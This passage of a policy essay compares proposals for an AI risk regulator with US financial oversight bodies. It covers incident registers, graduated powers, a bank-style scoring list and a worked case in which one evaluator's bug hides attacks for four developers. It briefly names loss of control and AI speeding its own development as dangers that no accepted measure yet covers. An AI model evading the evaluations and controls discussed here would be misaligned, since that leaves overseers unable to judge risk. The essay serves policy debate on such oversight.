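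A public body should probably hold the data itself. American stock exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator jointly run the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of securities trading. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take it over, concluding that having 29 joint owners made it hard to administer. *Letting the CAT in*, a summary by the law firm Katten, quotes the SEC's chairman as saying that running the database had come to cost "nearly $250 million a year". An incident register would be far smaller but would present a similar choice between public control and joint ownership by competitors.

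The new body would need analysts whose job is to look for similarities across developers, because data alone doesn't give a controller a good model of the system it oversees. In 2007 Fed officials knew about the two Bear Stearns funds but mistook a common problem for a rare one. The analysts could give every developer's models the same tasks, measure how often the models fail in the same way, and run exercises on what would happen if a widely used supplier failed.

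### Powers between a letter and a shutdown

The council can send an agency a recommendation or put a company under Fed supervision, with little in between that it can impose itself. Three SEC commissioners could therefore hold up its favoured reform of money market funds. A new body would need several steps it could take by its own decision:

- order a company to preserve records and hand them over;
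- order an evaluator to tell all its customers about a fault;
- require a second evaluation by a different firm;
- limit who can use a model, or which tools it can use;
- suspend a release or a service.

The body's director could approve the less burdensome steps without the board, but the last two would need a board vote. The body could also pair duties with benefits, as happened with the clearing houses, which got access to the Fed along with stricter rules. Developers might get warnings about new threats and protection from antitrust claims when they share safety information.

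In an emergency, the council can only bring forward the start of a form of supervision whose rules have taken years to write, whereas the Fed could act within days in March 2020. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident and fine those who defy the order up to $20 million a day. Such an order needs to expire after a set period, say 14 days, unless the board renews it, and those subject to it need to be able to challenge it quickly in court.

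### Acting without a known probability

MetLife won in court partly because the council had seemed to promise an estimate of how likely the company was to fail and then didn't provide one. Nobody can give a reliable probability for a kind of AI accident that has never happened, so Congress should state in the law that the body doesn't have to provide one. The body should still have to show how the harm would spread. Woodall, the council's insurance member, was right to complain that the council never did this for Prudential.

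The body could require more evidence for more expensive measures. In a hypothetical case, a shared fault could do $1 billion of damage. Second evaluations for four developers would cost $20 million, so they would be worthwhile if they lowered the chance of that damage by at least 2 percentage points. Holding back four models for ten days, at $10 million a day each, would cost $400 million and would have to lower the chance by at least 40 points. If the damage could reach $100 billion, these minimum reductions would fall to 0.02 and 0.4 points.

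The body wouldn't know the true reduction in risk in either case. But a judge could check whether it had described a believable path to harm, used a defensible range for the damage and tried the cheaper measure first. A regulator can honestly meet that test, unlike a requirement for a precise cost-benefit analysis of a rare disaster.

### Staff that outlast an administration

Fees on large financial firms pay for the OFR, but the Treasury still cut the office to about a third of its former size. A body responsible for AI risk would therefore need a minimum level of funding set in law as well as a secure source of money. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), a Lawfare essay, proposes a levy on companies that sell computing power, with upper and lower limits in the statute.

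Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, the council's fiscal 2027 budget of $9.3 million would pay for nine engineers. A hundred would cost $100 million, somewhat less than the OFR spent in 2024. The industry could afford that, but few government pay scales allow a $1 million salary.

Fixed terms for the body's leaders would protect it less than they would have in the past. Thomas notes that after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. A legal duty to collect certain data and publish certain totals by a set date may protect the body better, because anyone can see when it misses the deadline.

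### Eleven months against seven weeks

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Prudential's designation, from the start of stage 3 to the final vote | 11 months |
| MetLife's, from July 2013 to December 2014 | About 17 months |
| The Fed's standards for GE Capital, after its designation | 2 years |
| A model's median stay at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, February 2024 to June 2026 | About 7 weeks |
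| Irregular's usual time to return evaluation results | 48 to 72 hours |

If each model led for seven weeks, about ten would have held the lead during the council's review of MetLife. This count is rough because seven weeks is a median, not an average. A body that designated AI models the way the council designated insurers would usually finish its review after customers had moved on to newer ones.

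The comparison is a little unfair to the council, because it designates companies, which last much longer than models. OpenAI and Google will probably still be in business ten models from now, and their suppliers may be too. A body responsible for AI risk should apply the duties that need slow, careful argument to developers, suppliers and practices, and write them in advance. It has to make decisions about a single model within days or weeks.

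Capacity matters as much as legal power. Khan counts roughly five leading developers. If each released six important models a year and every review took 30 days, the body would have 900 days of reviews each year, or about two and a half under way at once on average. Releases tend to cluster, so it would need capacity for more. OpenAI's proposal would make evaluation mandatory but let a developer release its model if the government missed the deadline, so with too few evaluators the requirement would do little more than delay releases.

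### A yearly list of banks

The Financial Stability Board, the international body of financial authorities, has a method that avoids arguing each case from the beginning. Every November it publishes a list of banks whose failure could shake the world economy, and those banks must hold extra capital. Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian financial news site, reports that the list of November 25, 2026 has 29 banks. Regulators score them on five criteria with equal weight:

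- size;
- interconnectedness with other financial firms;
- substitutability, or how hard it would be to replace the bank's services;
- complexity;
- activity across borders.

Each score is roughly the bank's share of the total for a large sample of banks. Suppose a bank has 4% of the total for size, 2% for substitutability and 3% for each of the others. Its overall score is 3%, so it falls in the second of five bands and must hold extra capital equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets. If those assets total $1 trillion, the extra capital is $15 billion.

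| Extra capital | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | None |
| 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 2.0% | 5 |
| 1.5% | 7 |
| 1.0% | 16 |

Regulators try to keep the top band empty to discourage banks from growing into it. In 2026 BNP Paribas moved up from the 1.5% band to the 2% band, and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down from 1.5% to 1%. Regulators didn't have to show that either bank would wreck the economy. They publish the totals and the thresholds, so a bank can work out beforehand how much more capital an expansion will require. MetLife, by contrast, got a yes-or-no decision and then didn't know how much capital it would need.

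But the method is slow. The 2026 list uses data from the end of 2025, and the higher requirements apply from January 2028. Scores are also shares of a total, so they don't change if every bank doubles its risky trading at once. Nor would they show the risk from the ten funds all holding the same assets, because each fund's share would be modest.

An AI version could borrow the five criteria and add one for similarity.

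| Criterion | What could be counted for AI |
|---|---|
| Size | How much people and companies use a developer's models |
| Interconnectedness | Access credentials that let its agents act on other companies' systems |
| Substitutability | Essential services with no tested replacement for the model |
| Complexity | How long agents run, and with which tools, before a person checks them |
| Activity across borders | Countries where essential services depend on the models |
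| Similarity (new) | Shared evaluators, and how often models make the same mistakes |

The last row matters most for cross-developer risk, and the body could score suppliers on it too. An evaluator that does all the safety tests for four developers has a 100% share. If two of them moved half their testing elsewhere, its share would fall to 75%. A high score could lead to duties instead of extra capital requirements. For example, the supplier could have to keep full records and report faults within a day, and the developers could have to use a second evaluator. If two evaluators each missed a danger 5% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it only 0.25% of the time. The figure would be higher if they used similar tests.

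Everything in the table measures how far a failure would spread, not how dangerous a model is, which is much harder to measure. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of testing the most capable models, and that benchmarks keep becoming too easy for new models. A list could therefore begin before that science exists. But a little-used model that is exceptionally good at hacking would get a low score, so a list can't replace tests before release.

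### The plans of 2026

Most American proposals have instead borrowed from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, funded by brokerage firms, that writes and enforces rules for them under the SEC's supervision. By July 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary and the council's chair, had helped draw up a plan for a similar independent AI regulator, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. The regulator would report to the SEC, but its funding and the SEC's role were still unclear.

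Officials later circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation. The order had stalled by late August, according to the headline of The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The law firm briefing *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) suggests that the voluntary White House accord of September could still shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even at companies that didn't sign.

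The fullest public proposal for such a body by an AI executive comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes a standards body that would test the most capable models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Developers would submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. Hassabis hoped the body would be operating "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). There was no public sign of it by the beginning of December.

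Thomas had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, and he specifies much of what Hassabis leaves open. He dismisses committees like the council with one word, "cumbersome".

| Requirement | Hassabis | Thomas | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | National security dangers of advanced models | Catastrophic AI risk | Incidents with the most powerful systems |
| Reach | Developers of models that pass set benchmarks | Developers above 10^26 training calculations, with separate rules for foreign and open models | Systems above cost and revenue thresholds |
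| Data | Test results, and cooperation on flaws found after release | Audits of members, and a direct line from their safety officers | Incident reports within 15 days |
| Strongest power | Eventually, no sale without a pass | Binding rules and sanctions, and suspension by a government supervisor | Ordered shutdown |
| Legal safeguards | None described | Stated reasons, public comment and appeal to a court | Consultation with other agencies |
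| Money | Mostly from industry | Levy on computing providers | No special source described |
| Status in late 2026 | Proposal | Proposal | In a House committee |

Each of these proposals could help detect shared faults, since a body that tests every developer's models can compare the results. But none makes such comparisons its main purpose or provides for direct supervision of private evaluators. These omissions are odd, given that one evaluator's mistake affected four developers that summer, although Hassabis and Thomas both published before most of the facts were known.

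Under self-regulation, an industry body may write one set of adequate rules and then stop. Thomas has a good answer to this weakness. The government supervisor he proposes could request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the result was poor. This resembles the pressure the council put on the SEC over money market funds, except that the supervisor could carry out the threat itself.

Nguyen and colleagues accept the basic form but worry about who pays. They compare the body to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose securities they rated and lost public trust in 2008. They would have neutral funders pay for writing the safety standards, industry pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a public purpose run the evaluations. Companies would commit both funds and access for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. They also want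 the body to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, since a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date.

Thomas's levy would probably not meet their demand for neutral money, but it comes fairly close. A payer has influence because it can stop paying, but a company can't refuse a levy set by law.

The bigger disagreement is over whether the body should have the power to block a release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, modeled on the aviation regulator, that can block releases from its first day. OpenAI's evaluator would not have that power. Amodei has the better case on the council's record, because recipients of advice tend to follow only the parts they like. But a veto from the first day would depend on tests that nobody has yet shown to be reliable, which is the reason Hassabis gives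 for starting with a voluntary stage.

In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed an international Geotechnology Stability Board in *Foreign Affairs*, modeled on the Financial Stability Board. It would help governments prevent AI crises and stop them from spreading between countries. The Financial Stability Board can't make binding law, but its members promise to adopt its standards, and it publishes how well they do. An AI board with the same powers could agree on a common incident form and a list of important suppliers, but it couldn't stop a developer from releasing a model. No government appears to have tried to create one.

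Congress may act next. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to expand incident reporting. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that both parties are interested in AI legislation but that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

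### One faulty evaluator, three kinds of regulator

Suppose an evaluator's software has a bug that hides some of the attacks a model completes. Four developers use the software to check whether their new models can break into computer networks. When an engineer at the evaluator finds the bug, two of the models are already on sale and the others are due out in two and four weeks.

A council like the FSOC might consist of the heads of the Commerce Department, Homeland Security and a few other agencies, none of which supervises evaluators. It would hear about the bug when a developer chose to tell one of its members. The members could then talk within hours, as bank regulators did in March 2023, and ask all four developers to test again. If a developer refused, the council could recommend action to an agency, which would have 90 days to reply. Putting the evaluator under supervision would take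 eleven months at the pace of Prudential's designation. By then the two unreleased models would be on sale, and perhaps already obsolete.

Every developer has reason to want a valid test, so most might repeat it without an order. But the council is weakest when a developer fears that a rival will release first.

**A body like FINRA**, in its mature form, can inspect its members' records and order them to repeat the test. It would probably have the facts within a few days if its rules require members to report faults at their suppliers. Under Thomas's procedure, a developer that contests a finding goes through settlement talks, a formal decision and three levels of appeal. The developer with a release in two weeks could release its model before that process ended, unless the rules prohibit selling a model without a valid test. In Hassabis's voluntary stage, nobody could stop the release.

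If the standards body does all the testing, the bug is in its own software, and it has to admit that it wrongly passed four models. It would also have created the dependence that makes shared evaluators risky. A FINRA for AI would therefore need at least two evaluation teams with separately written tests, which supports Nguyen and colleagues' plan to spread the work among several institutions.

**A body with powers of direction.** The evaluator must report the bug within 24 hours, so by Tuesday the body knows who all four customers are and which test runs the bug affected. It orders everyone to keep their records and sends the models to a second evaluator, which can test two at a time and needs three days for each. The body sends the models already on sale first and limits their riskiest hacking tools in the meantime. By the following Monday all four customers have valid results, and neither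 planned release is delayed.

The bug may prove harmless, in which case customers will have needlessly lost some features for several days. A larger problem arises if one of the released models is open-weight, because no order can recall copies people have already downloaded.

Most of the advantage in this case comes from the two least burdensome powers, requiring fault reports and seeing a list of customers. Either of the other bodies could have these powers too. The power to suspend a release matters only if the new test goes badly and the developer won't cooperate.

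### Where finance is a poor guide

A body responsible for AI risk would start with a worse process model than the Fed had in 2007. An examiner can read a fund's leverage from its accounts, but AI developers have no comparable figure for how much damage their models could do. Training compute comes closest, and several laws rely on it, but Thomas concedes that it measures scale rather than ability. Khan says that two of the dangers in OpenAI's proposal, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development, have no accepted measure.

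Such a body would also have no equivalent of a lender of last resort. The run on Treasuries in March 2020 ended because sellers wanted cash and the Federal Reserve could create it. Nothing comparable can undo a data theft or the spread of malicious software. A regulator could have developers withdraw an agent's access credentials, revert to an older model and help victims repair their systems, but these measures only limit further damage.

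Some of the damage from AI may be permanent. In 2023 the government could protect Silicon Valley Bank's depositors because their losses were in dollars, but a dangerous model that thousands of people have copied stays in circulation. A body responsible for AI risk should therefore put more weight on prevention than a financial regulator does, and be more willing to act on incomplete evidence, even though that means more false alarms.

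Foreign AI models are also harder to regulate than foreign banks. A foreign bank that wants to do business in dollars generally needs American banks or payment systems, which gives American regulators leverage over it. People can download a foreign model without going through any such intermediary. Thomas would make American companies that run a downloaded foreign model responsible for having it tested, but he admits that a determined individual could get around any rule.

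In other ways, AI is easier to oversee than finance. It has only a handful of leading developers, compared with thousands of financial firms. A developer can change a model on its own servers within hours. Evaluators can rerun a test on the same model with one detail changed, whereas nobody can rerun the market turmoil of March 2020 with different rules for hedge funds.

But switching off one developer's model can overload the others. Suppose four developers have equal shares of the market and each uses 80% of its computing capacity. If a regulator shuts one down and its customers move to the other three, their load rises by a third, to 107% of capacity, and all three start to fail. As with the ten funds, the danger comes from everyone moving at once. The regulator would need to know about this danger before using its emergency power.

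### Capture, power and the largest firms

Critics of industry-funded regulators expect the industry to take them over. The usual safeguard is a board with an independent majority. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, according to Thomas. But *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), an article on the small news site Bureaucracy Times, says that FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority. If that is right and the SEC agrees, the model that AI companies want to copy would lose its main safeguard.

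Thomas would require new independent governors to win a majority among both the industry governors and the sitting independents. This should keep out people the industry can't work with, but it also gives the industry a veto. With ten industry governors, any five could block a candidate. A safer rule would let the industry comment on candidates but not vote on them.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, written for the Roosevelt Institute think tank, Steele (2026) argues that self-regulatory organisations can be part of AI regulation but never all of it. The design requirements support the same conclusion. An industry body could write technical standards and run tests, where knowledge matters most. A public agency should hold the incident data and the power to suspend a release, because companies have the most reason to weaken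 those functions.

Under public control, a body that can stop a release can favour the president's friends. Hassabis's body could even coordinate a slowdown among competitors, which would be an illegal cartel in most industries. This is a serious objection, but the government already has similar power without the safeguards a law could add. Thomas recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and the White House then pressured OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. A law that required published reasons, an expiry date and a hearing before a judge would probably leave officials with less arbitrary power than they have now.

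The largest developers may gain from regulation they say they want. Compliance costs of $10 million a year would take 2% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but 0.025% for one that earns $40 billion. They would add 10% to the spending of a start-up that puts $100 million into computing, although Thomas thinks such costs are trivial beside the price of training an advanced model. Khan compares the requirements to a tollbooth that a young company reaches just as it tries to join the leaders.

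Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which protects small developers but leaves out the small firms that INSEAD Knowledge warns about. Duties that rise with a score, as banks' extra capital requirements do, would work better than a single threshold. Every company could file the same short incident report, and only those that many others depend on would pay for second evaluators and longer tests.

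The body would also have to avoid shutting out small evaluators. If only firms with large legal departments can win approval to test models, the market will shrink to two or three evaluators, and more developers will depend on each. The body could pay for new evaluators' first approval from its levy and publish its test tools for anyone to use, but it would have to keep the test questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them.
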